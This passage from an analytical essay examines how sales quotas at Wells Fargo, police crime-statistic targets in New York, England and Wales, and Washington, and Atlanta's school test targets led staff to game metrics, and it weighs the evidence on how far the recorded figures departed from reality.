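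### From a ratio to a daily quota

To keep the metric rising, the Community Bank's leaders raised their sales plans nearly every year until 2013. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the division from 2007, and her head of planning, Matthew Raphaelson, set goals for the regions, which passed them down to branches and bankers. Insiders called the plans "50/50 plans" because the leaders expected only half the regions to meet them. The phrase appears in Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which followed an inquiry by the company's independent directors.

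The governance researcher Brian Tayan describes in *The Wells Fargo Cross-Selling Scandal* (2019) how managers gave each branch a daily quota and added any shortfall to the next day's goal. Suppose a branch has a quota of 20 products a day but can sell only 18 to customers who want them. Its goal rises to 22 on the second day and 40 by the eleventh. Staff could never catch up honestly, but they could meet the quota each day by inventing two sales.

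Personal bankers could earn bonuses of up to 15 to 20 per cent of their salary, and tellers up to 3 per cent. In early 2012 a banker with about nine qualifying sales a day could earn $250 for the quarter, and one with 13 could earn $800.

Fear seems to have contributed more to the misconduct than money did. The directors' lawyers read 1,341 files on employees who had lost their jobs or resigned over sales misconduct. Those employees often blamed pressure to sell and seldom mentioned bonuses. Other evidence supports their accounts, although they had a reason to blame their managers. A daily report called the Motivator ranked districts and regions by sales. Each January in Los Angeles, district managers in costume formed two lines, and other managers ran between them to report their sales at a whiteboard. Bankers also held back accounts in December to help meet January's higher quotas, much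 as Soviet managers moved output from one month to another.

Under the Soviet ratchet, managers protected themselves by producing less than they could, but that would not have helped a banker whose goal was already too high to meet honestly. Suppose customers want 100 products a year from a branch with a goal of 110, and its staff fake the other 10 sales. If the goal then rises by 10 per cent a year, they have to fake 21 sales in the second year and 33 in the third. Regional leaders warned that the goals were growing in this way from a base full of what they called "junk" accounts.

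### How employees gamed the goals

The mildest method was to sell people products they did not need, which left no forgery for auditors to find if the customer had agreed. Bankers persuaded customers to open second checking accounts, or presented a debit card as if it came automatically with an account. They also signed up relatives. One branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts, and the manager's husband had 21.

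Other employees did without the customer's agreement. They opened accounts using personal details the bank already held, and forged signatures on the documents.

Employees adapted their tactics to the bank's checks on sales. At one time a new account earned sales credit only if it contained $100, so employees moved money from the customer's existing account, or deposited their own and then withdrew it. The bank called this simulated funding. The bank also rewarded bankers for online-banking profiles. These required an active debit card, so bankers made up PINs for cards that customers had never requested. Bill-payment services counted only after a first payment, so bankers encouraged customers to make a token payment.

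Employees replaced customers' phone numbers and email addresses with false ones, sometimes to hide an unauthorised account and sometimes to avoid a poor score on the bank's customer survey. One branch deleted at least 192 phone numbers. Across the bank, millions of customers' accounts listed a Wells Fargo email address, a generic wrong phone number, or the address of a branch or an employee's home.

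Each check was a proxy that the people it was meant to catch could manipulate. The division's main measure of quality was the share of new checking and savings accounts that received more than a trivial deposit. This share fell from about 90 per cent in 2005 to below 80 per cent in 2012, then rose above 95 per cent by 2016. Simulated funding inflated it, so the real decline to 2012 may have been steeper. The head of the Arizona region treated the minimum standard of 87.5 per cent almost as a target, and told a manager that a branch whose accounts were all funded was missing sales.

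### Why the controls failed

In 2002 the bank dismissed a group of employees in Fort Collins, Colorado, for gaming sales, and created a task force on the problem. In 2004 an internal investigator projected 680 gaming cases for the year, up from 63 in 2000. A background paper by the California State Assembly Banking and Finance Committee (2017) quotes the investigator's finding that staff felt "they cannot make sales goals without gaming the system" and feared for their jobs. Also in 2004, Tolstedt herself wrote that a bank that paid its staff only for sales per day was "asking for trouble".

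The Community Bank kept its sales goals, dismissed the employees it caught cheating, and gave their replacements the same quotas. Between 2011 and 2016 the company referred more than 23,000 employees for investigation and dismissed over 5,300, almost all of them from branches. About 1 per cent of branch staff lost their jobs this way each year. The share who cheated at some point must have been higher, because that figure included only those the bank caught, and it caught new people every year. The chief executive, John Stumpf, nevertheless took the figure to mean that 99 per cent were behaving properly.

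Leaders tolerated bad accounts because they feared that stricter rules would lose them good ones too. Witnesses told the directors' lawyers that Raphaelson thought it acceptable to sell ten poor accounts to get one good one. People outside the division saw only parts of the problem. The division's risk officer reported primarily to Tolstedt and only secondarily to the company's chief risk officer. The legal department looked mainly at likely damages, which it expected to be modest. The board did not learn how many people the bank had dismissed until regulators announced their settlements in September 2016.

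Allegations of misconduct peaked in the last quarter of 2013, when the *Los Angeles Times* exposed the practices, and declined as the bank lowered its sales goals. The bank also tightened its controls during this period, so it is impossible to tell from these figures which change helped more. In September 2016, 14 years after the dismissals in Fort Collins, the bank announced that it would abolish product sales goals in its branches. The new bonuses depended on customer service, and the California committee asked how the bank would stop employees from gaming that measure too. The question was fair because employees had already falsified phone numbers to avoid customer surveys.

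### The directors' inquiry and other investigations

The directors' inquiry produced the most detailed public account of the sales goals. A committee of four directors oversaw it, and the law firm Shearman & Sterling conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. The directors concluded that the root cause was a distorted sales culture and performance management system, which, combined with aggressive management, pushed employees to sell products customers didn't want and sometimes to open unauthorised accounts. They also concluded that the company's decentralised structure had given the division's leaders too much freedom to resist scrutiny.

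But the board was judging its own bank through a committee of sitting directors, including the chairman. The committee concluded that managers had kept the board from seeing the scale of the problem. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed, on her lawyers' advice. The investigators did not question Richard Kovacevich, who had been chief executive when the sales strategy took hold, and they largely cleared Tim Sloan, a long-serving senior executive who had just succeeded Stumpf. On the day Wells Fargo (2017) released the findings, the chairman said the board had "total confidence in management".

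Sloan resigned two years later. Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee concluded in *Uniquely Flawed* (2020) that the bank was no closer to complying with regulators' orders when he left than when he took over, and that the directors had failed to hold his team to account. They also criticised the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), for taking no meaningful action on the information it had about sales misconduct. The staff had a partisan interest in blaming officials of the Obama years, though the OCC's slowness is hard to dispute. The committee's Republicans attributed the bank's problems to bad management, but Democrats thought it was too big to manage.

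Prosecutors took a harsher view of Tolstedt's motives than the directors did. The directors thought she and her risk officer had probably withheld the dismissal figures to deal with the problem on their own terms. In the 2020 statement of facts, the bank admitted that the head of its Community Bank had misled investors so that they would keep relying on the metric. The statement was negotiated, but the bank had little reason to admit to more than it had done. The investigations differ on who should have intervened, but all describe extreme pressure to sell.

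### Penalties, the growth cap and the executives

In September 2016 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million to federal regulators and Los Angeles. It later settled a class action by customers for $142 million. The Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion* describes the largest settlement, reached in February 2020. It includes $500 million for investors because unused, unneeded and unauthorised accounts had inflated the cross-sell metric, as the SEC's *Wells Fargo to Pay $500 Million for Misleading Investors* (2020) explains.

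In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond about $1.95 trillion in assets until it improved its governance and risk management. Axios' *Federal Reserve ends scandal-era restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025) calls this the bank's most painful regulatory punishment. The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the cap in June 2025 and ended the rest of the order in March 2026, according to Reg Report's *Fed drops 2018 Wells Fargo enforcement order* (2026). That left one public enforcement action out of more than a dozen, according to American Banker's *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order*. Some of these actions were for misconduct unrelated to the sales goals, including charging customers for unneeded car insurance and illegally repossessing the cars of military personnel.

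The board cancelled or reclaimed about $69 million of Stumpf's pay and $67 million of Tolstedt's. Both received lifetime bans from the banking industry. Banking Dive reports that Tolstedt was the only executive to face prison and that a court sentenced her in 2023 to six months of home confinement and three years of probation. The remaining cases ended in 2025. Two former audit executives settled for a total of $150,000 after the OCC had ordered them to pay $8.5 million. American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* reports that the regulator then settled without payment with the division's former risk officer, on whom it had earlier imposed a $10 million penalty.

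### How many accounts were false

Early estimates came from the consulting firm PwC, which the bank had hired to look for accounts that customers might not have authorised. Stumpf (2016) told the Senate in *Testimony of John Stumpf* that PwC had reviewed 82 million deposit accounts and flagged about 1.5 million, or 1.9 per cent. It also flagged 565,000 credit cards, or 5.8 per cent of those opened. In August 2017 Wells Fargo (2017) announced that a wider review, covering January 2009 to September 2016, had found about 3.5 million potentially unauthorised accounts out of more than 165 million, or 2.1 per cent.

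The true share could be higher or lower. The reviewers relied on patterns of use, so they probably flagged some accounts that customers had asked for and then neglected. But they did not look for useless accounts that customers had agreed to, or review any accounts opened before 2009. The 3.5 million also excludes 528,000 suspect enrolments in bill-payment services.

The direct cost to customers was small. About 190,000 of the flagged accounts had incurred fees, and the refunds came to roughly $6 million, or $32 per account.

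Consultants to the directors also found that removing the suspect accounts for 2011 to 2015 never lowered the cross-sell metric, which was about six, by more than 0.04. But the bank's managers knew that as many as 10 per cent of the products in the metric had gone unused for a year, which would be about 0.6 products per household. They developed a second metric that counted only products in use, but decided not to publish it, partly because investors might ask about past sales practices.

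Unused products had an even greater effect on the metric's growth, which the bank advertised to investors. In 2013 the metric rose by 0.11 to a record, but none of that increase reflected real progress. Adding a type of money-transfer account to the count contributed 0.04, and products that had been inactive for at least a year contributed the rest.

### Did the goals do more harm than good?

Stumpf defended cross-selling to the Senate as a way to deepen customer relationships, and the strategy brought in real business for years. The great majority of accounts showed no sign of fraud. Tayan notes that customers with several products were significantly more profitable, and that the bank came through the 2008 financial crisis in better condition than most rivals.

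Some of this evidence is weak. Richer customers tend to buy more products and would be more profitable anyway, and the bank did well in the crisis partly because it had avoided the riskiest mortgage products. Still, years of selling must have produced many useful accounts. Judging the quotas would require comparing the results with those of the same bank offering the same products without ever-rising quotas. The investigators were looking for misconduct and did not attempt this. The case also came to light through journalists and regulators, so it is poor evidence of how sales quotas usually turn out.

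Even at a rate of 2 per cent, false accounts could outweigh the benefits of the other 98 per cent if each one cost the bank far more than a real account earned. The 2020 settlement alone was nearly 500 times the fees the bank refunded after its account reviews. The visible losses stayed small for over a decade and then jumped when the public learned of the practices, whereas Hanson suggested that losses would grow in proportion to the activity.

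The balance looks different for shareholders, customers and staff, so the three tests need separate answers for each.

By 2013, the sales metric clearly no longer tracked the number of products customers used. The quotas may have raised profits for shareholders in the early years. They are much less likely to have done so from about 2010, because many managers already thought the sales plans far exceeded what customers wanted, and Stumpf testified that the bank lost money on accounts opened without permission. The harm to shareholders includes more than $3 billion in penalties and settlements, and over seven years of restricted growth. The bank's market value also fell by about $7.8 billion after the 2016 settlements, but part of that fall reflected penalties investors expected, so adding it to the $3 billion would count some losses twice. The later quotas were very probably an outright failure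 for shareholders. Whether the quotas failed them over the whole period since 1998 depends on how much of the early profit came from the quotas, which nobody has established.

The metric was a poor guide to whether the bank was meeting customers' needs. Some customers must have gained a useful account because a banker with a quota suggested it, and they may well outnumber the people with false accounts. The sales goals plainly harmed the people whose names employees used. The fees were small, but the refunds do not measure the misuse of people's identities, and some customers also suffered damaged credit ratings. The net effect on customers as a whole is uncertain.

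The bank measured its staff's success by their place in the sales rankings. Turnover is a better guide to how they fared, although people leave jobs for many reasons. Between 2011 and 2015 the Community Bank lost at least 30 per cent of its employees in every twelve-month period, and at one point 41 per cent. The quotas can explain only part of this, since turnover among tellers in 2010 was 33 per cent a year at Wells Fargo and 28 per cent at other financial companies. The bank scored well in surveys of employee engagement, and its top salespeople won bonuses and promotions. But thousands of others lost their jobs or faced discipline for cheating, and some sued the bank, claiming it had dismissed them for refusing to cheat. In high-pressure regions such as Los Angeles and Arizona, the goals probably left most branch staff worse off.

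## Police crime statistics: audits, testimony and independent counts

Outsiders could not count how many Wells Fargo customers wanted their accounts, but crime is easier to check. Medical examiners count the dead, hospitals treat gunshot wounds, insurers pay for stolen cars, and in some countries interviewers ask thousands of households whether anyone has robbed or attacked them. Police chiefs have little influence over these figures. Crime statistics are therefore a good test of whether an indicator can be corrupted while the thing it measures really improves.

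### From a phone call to a crime figure

Suppose a woman comes home to find her front door open and her television gone. She calls the police, a dispatcher logs the call, and an officer visits, writes a report and classifies the offence. In Washington, a sergeant or lieutenant then checks the report, and once it is approved the incident enters the public crime figures, according to *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (D.C. Office of the Inspector General, 2026). The figures cover nine offences, including homicide, robbery and burglary, and count only the most serious offence in each incident.

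A crime can drop out of the count at any of these stages. The officer may talk the victim out of making a report, or never write one, or someone may merge several crimes into one. In August 2025 a Washington police supervisor told a dispatcher to log three calls under a single number, apparently believing they were about the same event. The calls were about three separate burglaries, and the mistake came to light only because the dispatcher questioned the instruction.

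Police can also downgrade a crime by recording it as a less serious offence than the facts support. In the House Oversight Committee Majority Staff's *Leadership Breakdown* (2025), a Washington police commander describes a break-in in which a television was stolen, which officers recorded as an unlawful entry and a theft. Both labels were technically true, but the proper charge was burglary, and unlawful entry is not one of the nine published offences. Finally, someone can change the offence after a report is approved. Washington's records system let authorised users do this without notifying the officer who wrote the report.

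Many changes to crime reports are legitimate. Camera footage may contradict the first account, or a witness may withdraw a statement. One altered report therefore proves little, so auditors look for a pattern, such as far more downgrades than upgrades.

Misrecording distorts a trend only if the rate of misrecording changes. Suppose a city has 1,000 robberies one year and 950 the next, and the police record 90 per cent of them in the first year and 80 per cent in the second. The official count falls from 900 to 760, a drop of 16 per cent instead of the real 5 per cent. If the police had recorded 80 per cent in both years, the counts would have been too low but would still have shown the 5 per cent fall. Alec Nove's "law of equal cheating" applies the same reasoning to Soviet industry.

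### Compstat and the New York decline

In 1994, New York Police Commissioner William Bratton and his deputy Jack Maple introduced Compstat, which gave the department's commanders a strong reason to care about these totals. Staff compiled up-to-date crime figures for every precinct, and senior officers questioned precinct commanders about them in front of their colleagues. Commanders had to show that they knew where crime was rising and had sent officers there. Those who could not risked losing their posts. Police departments across the United States copied the system, and Washington's department adopted parts of it from 2002.

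Compstat rewarded commanders as much for recording fewer robberies as for preventing them. They answered for the total and also supervised the people who wrote the reports.

John Eterno, a former New York police captain, and Eli Silverman, a criminologist, surveyed retired captains and higher-ranking officers in 2008. Of the 491 who replied, more than 100 said that pressure to reduce crime had led some commanders to manipulate the figures. In interviews, retired officers said that supervisors searched eBay and catalogues for lower prices than the victim had given, because theft became a major felony when the goods were worth more than $1,000. They also said that some commanders went to crime scenes, or sent aides, to persuade victims not to file complaints. In a later survey of nearly 2,000 retired officers of all ranks, roughly half of the recent retirees said they personally knew of manipulated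 reports.

These surveys are good evidence that downgrading was widely known, but they cannot measure how common it was. Retirees with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, several officers may have remembered the same altered report, and an officer who saw a few altered reports may also have seen thousands of honest ones. There is also direct evidence from one Brooklyn precinct, where an officer named Adrian Schoolcraft secretly recorded his supervisors. The department's own investigators later confirmed that police there had altered crime reports or failed to file them.

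In 2011 Commissioner Raymond Kelly appointed a Crime Reporting Review Committee of former federal prosecutors. Two of them, David Kelley and Sharon McCarthy, completed its report in 2013. The department's internal auditors had put the error rate in crime reports at about 1.5 per cent. The committee found that the errors tended to downgrade crimes, that their pattern partly supported the stories about particular precincts, and that they could appreciably affect certain crime rates. By then crime was often changing by only a few per cent a year, so errors of this size could turn a small rise into a small fall, though they would barely affect a decline of 80 per cent.

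In *The City That Became Safe* (2012), the criminologist Franklin Zimring reported that between 1990 and 2009 New York's recorded rates fell by 82 per cent for homicide, 84 per cent for robbery, 86 per cent for burglary and 94 per cent for car theft. To check these figures, he looked for measures that the police did not control. The health authorities' count of homicides closely followed the police count. Insurance claims for stolen cars fell about as steeply as recorded car thefts, and insurers' figures also supported the fall in burglary. For robbery, he could use the number of people killed by robbers, because a death is much harder to hide than a theft.

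Misrecording alone could explain the fall in robbery only if the police in 2009 left out more than four-fifths of the robberies they would have counted in 1990. Nothing in the surveys or audits suggests fraud on that scale.

Zimring's checks work best for crimes that leave a body or an insurance claim. Officers have more discretion in how they record assaults and ordinary thefts. Eterno and Silverman pointed out that in the early 2000s New York's emergency rooms treated more people for assault while the police recorded fewer assaults. Hospitals may have changed how they coded injuries, and many victims never call the police, so this doesn't prove that the police hid assaults. But it is a reason to trust the official decline in assault less than the decline in murder.

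New York therefore only partly meets the first test of an outright failure. Recorded crime differed from independent measures for some offences and probably exaggerated some later annual falls, but the large decline was real.

The decline in crime was real, but that does not show that Compstat contributed to it, which is the second test. Murders began to fall in 1991, three years before Compstat, and crime fell across the country in the 1990s. Zimring noted that New York's decline was about twice as large as the nation's and lasted longer, and he thought policing was the most likely reason for much of the difference. But the city had also hired thousands of officers and changed how they patrolled, and he could not separate Compstat's effect from the effects of those changes. In *Did Ceasefire, Compstat, and Exile Reduce Homicide?* (2005), Richard Rosenfeld, Robert Fornango and Eric Baumer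 compared New York's homicide trend in the 1990s with the trends in other large American cities. After they allowed for other influences on violence, New York's trend did not differ significantly from the others. A comparison of one city with others can easily miss a moderate effect, so their result leaves the question open.

On the third test, even a small effect on murder would have been a large benefit. New York had more than 2,200 murders in 1990 and 471 in 2009. If Compstat accounted for just one-twentieth of that fall, it was preventing nearly 90 murders a year by 2009. The harms include victims whose cases nobody investigated and the pressure Compstat put on commanders to produce large numbers of street stops. Police stopped people more than 685,000 times in 2011, and nearly nine in ten stops led to neither an arrest nor a summons. A federal judge ruled in 2013 that the department's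 stop practices were unconstitutional. Stops then fell by more than 95 per cent within a few years while murder stayed low, so most of the stops had probably done little to prevent murder. If Compstat caused some of the decline in murder, which is likely but unproven, it looks more like a partial success than an outright failure.

### England and Wales: one crime in five left out

England and Wales have a better independent measure than New York. Since the early 1980s, interviewers for what is now the Crime Survey for England and Wales have asked a large random sample of people about crimes against them, including those they never reported. Police forces cannot improve the survey's results by rewriting reports, though the survey cannot cover murder and leaves out crimes against shops and other businesses.

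The Office for National Statistics compared police figures with the survey for the offences that both cover. It found that between 2006/07 and 2011/12 police-recorded crime fell by 33 per cent and crime measured by the survey fell by 17 per cent. If the survey was accurate, the police in 2011/12 recorded about 81 crimes for every 100 they would have recorded under their 2006/07 practice (0.67 ÷ 0.83). Regular outside audits had ended in 2007, and the statisticians suspected that police compliance with the recording rules had slipped since then.

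In November 2013 James Patrick, a constable in London's Metropolitan Police, told a parliamentary committee that officers were downgrading crimes or failing to record them. In January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority withdrew the "National Statistics" badge, its mark of quality, from police-recorded crime figures. The committee blamed numerical targets in its report. The government had scrapped national police targets in 2010, but many forces and local police commissioners still had their own.

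Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary then audited all 43 police forces. For *Crime-recording: making the victim count* (2014), its inspectors examined more than 8,000 reports of crime from the public to check whether the police had recorded the offences they should have. The police had failed to record 19 per cent of the crimes, which implies more than 800,000 unrecorded crimes a year. They had left out 26 per cent of sexual offences and 33 per cent of violent offences. The inspectors also reviewed 3,246 decisions to cancel a recorded crime and found that 664 were wrong, including more than 200 that involved reports of rape.

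The audit's 19 per cent is close to the shortfall implied by the survey. But the audit measured the share of reported crimes that were unrecorded at one time, while the comparison with the survey measured how much recording had declined over five years.

The inspectors attributed much of the under-recording to officers who did not know the rules and supervisors who did not check their work. Some staff also told them about pressure to keep crime figures low. An audit can show that a crime is missing much more easily than it can show why, so the share due to targets is unknown. That share matters for judging the targets, but victims whose assaults went unrecorded lost the same chance of an investigation whatever the cause.

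Crime in England and Wales had still fallen. The survey estimate dropped from about 19 million incidents in 1995 to 7.3 million in the year to March 2014. The police figures therefore exaggerated the speed of a real decline, and England and Wales clearly pass the first test.

The available evidence does not settle the second test. Crime began to fall in the mid-1990s, before the main period of national police targets, and it fell in many other rich countries at the same time. Better locks and car immobilisers probably contributed. There is no similar group of police forces without targets to compare against, so the targets may have reduced crime somewhat or not at all. The third test is therefore unsettled too. If the targets achieved nothing, the harm to victims whose cases went unrecorded would make the policy an outright failure, even though the country became much safer.

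Recording improved after 2014. The inspectorate returned to each force, published its recording rate, and revisited those that did badly. Its estimate of the share of reported crimes that police recorded rose from 80.5 per cent in 2014 to about 92 per cent by its 2021–22 inspections. Recorded violence more than doubled in the years after the audit, while the survey showed no comparable increase. Police were recording more of the violence that people reported, and rule changes added offences such as harassment to the total. Anyone relying on the police figures alone would have mistaken much of this change for a rise in violence.

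### Washington: what the investigators found

In Washington, the accuracy of crime data became part of a fight over who should control the police. On 11 August 2025 President Donald Trump declared a crime emergency, took temporary control of the city's Metropolitan Police Department and sent in the National Guard. Local officials replied that violent crime had been falling since 2023, and Trump called their figures fake. A real decline would weaken the Republican case for the intervention and strengthen the Democratic case for the city's self-government.

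In May 2025 the department had already suspended a district commander, Michael Pulliam, over questionable changes to crime data. He denied making improper changes. The head of the police union said lieutenants and captains came to crime scenes and told officers to report lesser offences.

Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee interviewed Pulliam and the seven serving district commanders, and published their interim report in December 2025. The commanders attended five crime briefings a week with Chief Pamela Smith, two of them in person. Some said she humiliated people whose crime figures rose and transferred those who displeased her. One commander was called to the front after about 13 robberies in one night and came away feeling like a suspect: "I swear I did not commit them." The same commander said crimes in the nine published categories upset the chief more than other crimes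 did.

The most specific accusation was that police recorded armed assaults as endangerment with a firearm, an offence the city created in 2024 for reckless shooting that hits nobody. The police include assaults with a dangerous weapon in their published daily figures, but not endangerments. One commander described reporting an armed assault to superiors, being told it was an endangerment, and recording it as one. The House Oversight Committee Majority Staff concluded that Smith had encouraged her subordinates to manipulate the statistics. Smith, who had announced her resignation a few days earlier, denied ever authorising or supporting manipulation.

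Five days later, the House Oversight Committee Democratic Staff's *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025) drew on the same eight interviews and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. All the commanders agreed that crime had fallen since 2023. Several thought the daily figures were accurate, and one said that police would previously have recorded most endangerments as unlawful discharge of a weapon, an even lesser offence. The commander who had described the misclassified burglaries also said it would be foolish to hide crime because the chief would move officers to another district.

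These statements are easier to reconcile than the two reports suggest. A commander may need accurate data to plan patrols and still want a low published total, and crime may fall while someone exaggerates the decline. The public could not judge whether either party had chosen its quotations fairly, because the committee had not released the full transcripts. Mayor Muriel Bowser, a Democrat, counted 22 long quotations critical of Smith's management in the Republican report and found that 20 came from two people, according to Newsday (2025). The Republicans had not interviewed Smith or her assistant chiefs.

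The US Attorney for Washington, Jeanine Pirro, a Trump appointee, ran a separate investigation. Her office reviewed nearly 6,000 police reports and interviewed more than 50 witnesses. She announced that a "significant number" of reports had been misclassified, making crime look lower, but that she had found no grounds for criminal charges. FOX 5 DC's *MPD crime data reportedly skewed amid 'culture of coercive fear'* describes a draft of her office's findings. The prosecutor who wrote the draft concluded that the statistics were probably inaccurate and that police had deliberately downgraded some crimes.

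The Democratic staff cite small numbers from the draft. None of the six misclassified endangerments the prosecutor found should have been classified as an assault with a dangerous weapon, but ten aggravated assaults should have been. These findings give little support to the accusation about gunfire, though they don't cover burglary or crimes for which officers never wrote a report. Nobody can turn "significant" into an error rate for the city without the total number of errors and some account of how the office chose its 6,000 reports.

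Findings from inside the department carry more weight because they are harder to attribute to party interest. By April 2026 its internal affairs division had completed an investigation that upheld some claims against members of the leadership, according to *Comer* (2026), a statement by the House Oversight Committee's Republican chairman. Several officials received termination notices. In May the interim chief, Jeffery Carroll, announced that 13 officers were on leave in connection with the inquiry. By late July two had left the department and 11 were still on leave, Newsday (2026) reported. Carroll nevertheless said he had confidence in the crime numbers, according to WTOP's *Multiple high-ranking DC police leaders placed on leave after crime stats probe* (2026).

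On 28 July 2026 the city's Inspector General explained how misclassification could have gone unnoticed. Until about 2013, a Staff Review Unit independent of the patrol districts compared the offence in each report with the officer's written account and sent back those that did not match. The department disbanded the unit during a change of computer systems and never replaced it, yet official procedures still referred disputes to it for more than a decade. The department's current records system, introduced later, logs who edits reports, but nobody routinely read the logs. In interviews, staff described supervisors who influenced classifications to fit the trends they expected or wanted.

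The inspectors examined the department's controls and chose not to test whether its past figures were right. *DC agency confirms police rigged crime stats the Left pinned against Trump* (Crozier, 2026) nevertheless presented their work as proof of rigging. Because the controls had broken down, police could have falsified the figures with little risk of detection. The testimony and the personnel cases are evidence that some did, but none of this evidence establishes how much crime fell.

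### How much did crime fall in Washington?

Violent crime in Washington, D.C., fell 35 per cent from 2023 to 2024, according to official figures. For *Assessing Claims About the Reliability of D.C. Crime Data* (2025), FactCheck.org asked Jeff Asher, an analyst who compiles crime data from across the country, how reliable the figures were. He called the murder figures very reliable because they matched the Gun Violence Archive, an independent count of shootings, and the health department's data on firearm injuries. But he thought the police website probably overstated the overall decline in crime. The figures the department sent to the FBI did not seem to have the same problem.

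The Inspector General's findings suggest why. After the Staff Review Unit closed, the few remaining reviewers concentrated on meeting federal reporting rules, so they checked the FBI figures more carefully than the public ones. But the FBI figures are only partly independent of the public ones, because both start from the same officers' reports.

Deaths and injuries are a better check. With two weeks of 2025 left, the police had counted 125 homicides for the year, 31 per cent fewer than in 2024. Bowser cited hospital data in which firearm injuries fell by 33 per cent over the first ten months. Police cannot easily lower the hospital count by reclassifying shootings, because it depends on how many people arrive with bullet wounds.

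Gun crime counts provide another check on downgrading. If the police had increasingly hidden gun assaults, recorded gun assaults should have fallen faster than gun homicides, which are much harder to hide. The D.C. Criminal Justice Coordinating Council has published police counts of both.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun homicides | 235 | 154 | 107 |
| Gun assaults | 903 | 656 | 494 |
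| Gun assaults per gun homicide | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.6 |

Gun assaults fell more slowly than gun homicides, the opposite of what a growing cover-up would produce. But shootings may have become less deadly, which would raise the ratio of assaults to homicides and could hide some downgrading. The comparison also cannot detect misrecording that was equally common in all three years, or misrecording of burglaries or of assaults with knives or fists.

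In the first half of 2026, homicide in Washington fell by a further 41 per cent, but recorded aggravated assault rose by 45 per cent, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Crime in Washington, DC* (2026). In the other cities with data, aggravated assault barely changed on average. Axios D.C. (2026) reported that Washington police had recorded 768 assaults with a dangerous weapon by mid-August, up from 548 a year earlier.

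People may have attacked each other more often, or officers may have stopped downgrading crimes, which would make the rise a correction to the figures like the one in England and Wales. If better recording explained the whole increase, the 2025 figures would have missed nearly three in ten armed assaults.

The timing fits a change in pressure better than a change in procedure. The Metropolitan Police Department's *2026 Year-to-Date Crime Comparison* (2026) already showed a 39 per cent rise on 24 March, less than three months after Smith's departure. The department had launched new training on classification only in February, and it did not restrict editing rights until April. The Council on Criminal Justice's rates also imply that gun assaults accounted for only about a sixth of the increase. The rest came from assaults without guns, where officers have the most discretion and gunshot injuries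 cannot be used to check their classifications. A real rise in violence would also fit all of this evidence. Hospital records of stabbings and beatings could help decide between the explanations.

Even if the 2026 figures are the honest ones, the earlier decline remains. After the increase, recorded gun assaults in the first half of 2026 were still 42 per cent below the same months of 2023, and homicides were 65 per cent below. Pirro argued that the false figures meant Trump had reduced crime even more than people thought, because the starting point was higher. But published assault figures rose after Smith left. Her argument also assumes that the federal operation caused the later falls, which an error in the earlier data cannot show.

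Washington passes the first test for some offences, though the size of the gap remains unknown. As for the second test, there is little evidence that Smith's briefings caused the decline. She became chief in 2023, when violence was at a peak and would probably have fallen anyway, and crime was also dropping in other large cities. The federal operation complicates any comparison after August 2025. Commanders did use the figures to direct patrols, and one credited this with reducing crime in his district, but the department could have used the data this way without threatening people over the totals.

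The harms under the third test include demoralised commanders, transfers of experienced officers, and victims whose burglaries the police treated as less serious offences. The city also lost trusted figures just when it needed them to show that crime was already falling. The harsher briefings were an outright failure if they prevented no crime, and that may well be the case. Washington's older practice of weekly crime meetings is a separate case, with weaker evidence of harm and no good estimate of its benefits.

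### Who checks the repairs

The Metropolitan Police Department accepted all five of the Inspector General's recommendations. It is creating an Office of Data Integrity and Analytics, whose staff will check offence classifications, return faulty reports and track who makes the most errors. The department planned to begin reviewing reports in August 2026 and to have the office fully working by the new year. The reviewers will work outside the patrol districts, so they will no longer depend on the commanders whose totals they check. But the office is part of the police chief's executive office, and the 2025 accusations were about pressure from the chief. In England and Wales, the inspectors work for a separate body and publish their results for each force.

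The department also refused one part of the proposed review, a comparison of emergency calls with the crime reports that follow them. It argued that differences are to be expected because dispatchers use broad categories and know only what a caller tells them. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General replied that the comparison was meant to find calls that should have led to a report but did not, and asked the department to reconsider. New York's review committee had also wanted the police to compare more calls with reports. English inspectors start from the public's calls, and in this way found that police had failed to record a fifth of the crimes reported to them. Reviewers who read only finished reports can find a burglary recorded as unlawful entry, but they will miss any burglary for which the officer wrote no report.

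## Atlanta's school tests: erasure analysis and a second test

Teachers who falsified test results in Atlanta, Georgia, left more evidence than police officers who never write a report, because scanners can detect erased pencil marks. These erasures indicate how badly staff corrupted the official scores. Atlanta's pupils also took a federal test on which their teachers had almost nothing to gain by cheating, and its results help to establish whether pupils were learning more despite the cheating on the official test.

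### The state test and the district's targets

Every spring, pupils in Georgia's public schools took the Criterion-Referenced Competency Test (CRCT), a multiple-choice exam for grades 1 to 8 (roughly ages 6 to 14). It covered reading, English and mathematics, and from third grade, science and social studies. The results classed each pupil as below, meeting or exceeding the state's standard. They also helped determine whether a school had made enough progress under No Child Left Behind, the 2001 federal law that held schools accountable for test scores.

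Beverly Hall, who became Atlanta's superintendent in 1999, added targets of her own. Wilson, Bowers and Hyde, the governor's special investigators, describe them in *Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools* (2011). Every year the district gave each school targets for each grade, which required it to move pupils out of the bottom band and from the middle band into the top one. The weakest schools had to improve the most. If 60 per cent of one year's fourth-graders met the standard in mathematics, the next year's target might be 63 per cent. But the next year's fourth-graders were different children, so a school could miss its target simply because a strong class had moved up to fifth grade.

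When a school met 70 per cent of its targets, every employee, including the bus drivers, received a bonus of between $50 and $2,000. Hall received tens of thousands of dollars over the years. Successful schools also "made the floor". Their staff sat near the stage at a yearly celebration in the Georgia Dome, a football stadium, while everyone else sat high in the stands. Hall gave principals three years to meet their targets and replaced 90 per cent of them during her tenure. Principals in turn put pressure on their teachers. One made a teacher whose pupils had scored badly crawl under a table at a staff meeting.

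The investigators concluded that staff had a strong reason to cheat because they feared dismissal and ridicule, and that the bonuses gave them little reason to. Like Wells Fargo's dismissed employees, the staff who gave evidence had a reason to blame their managers. As at the bank, staff had to cheat more each year to keep up with goals based on false results.

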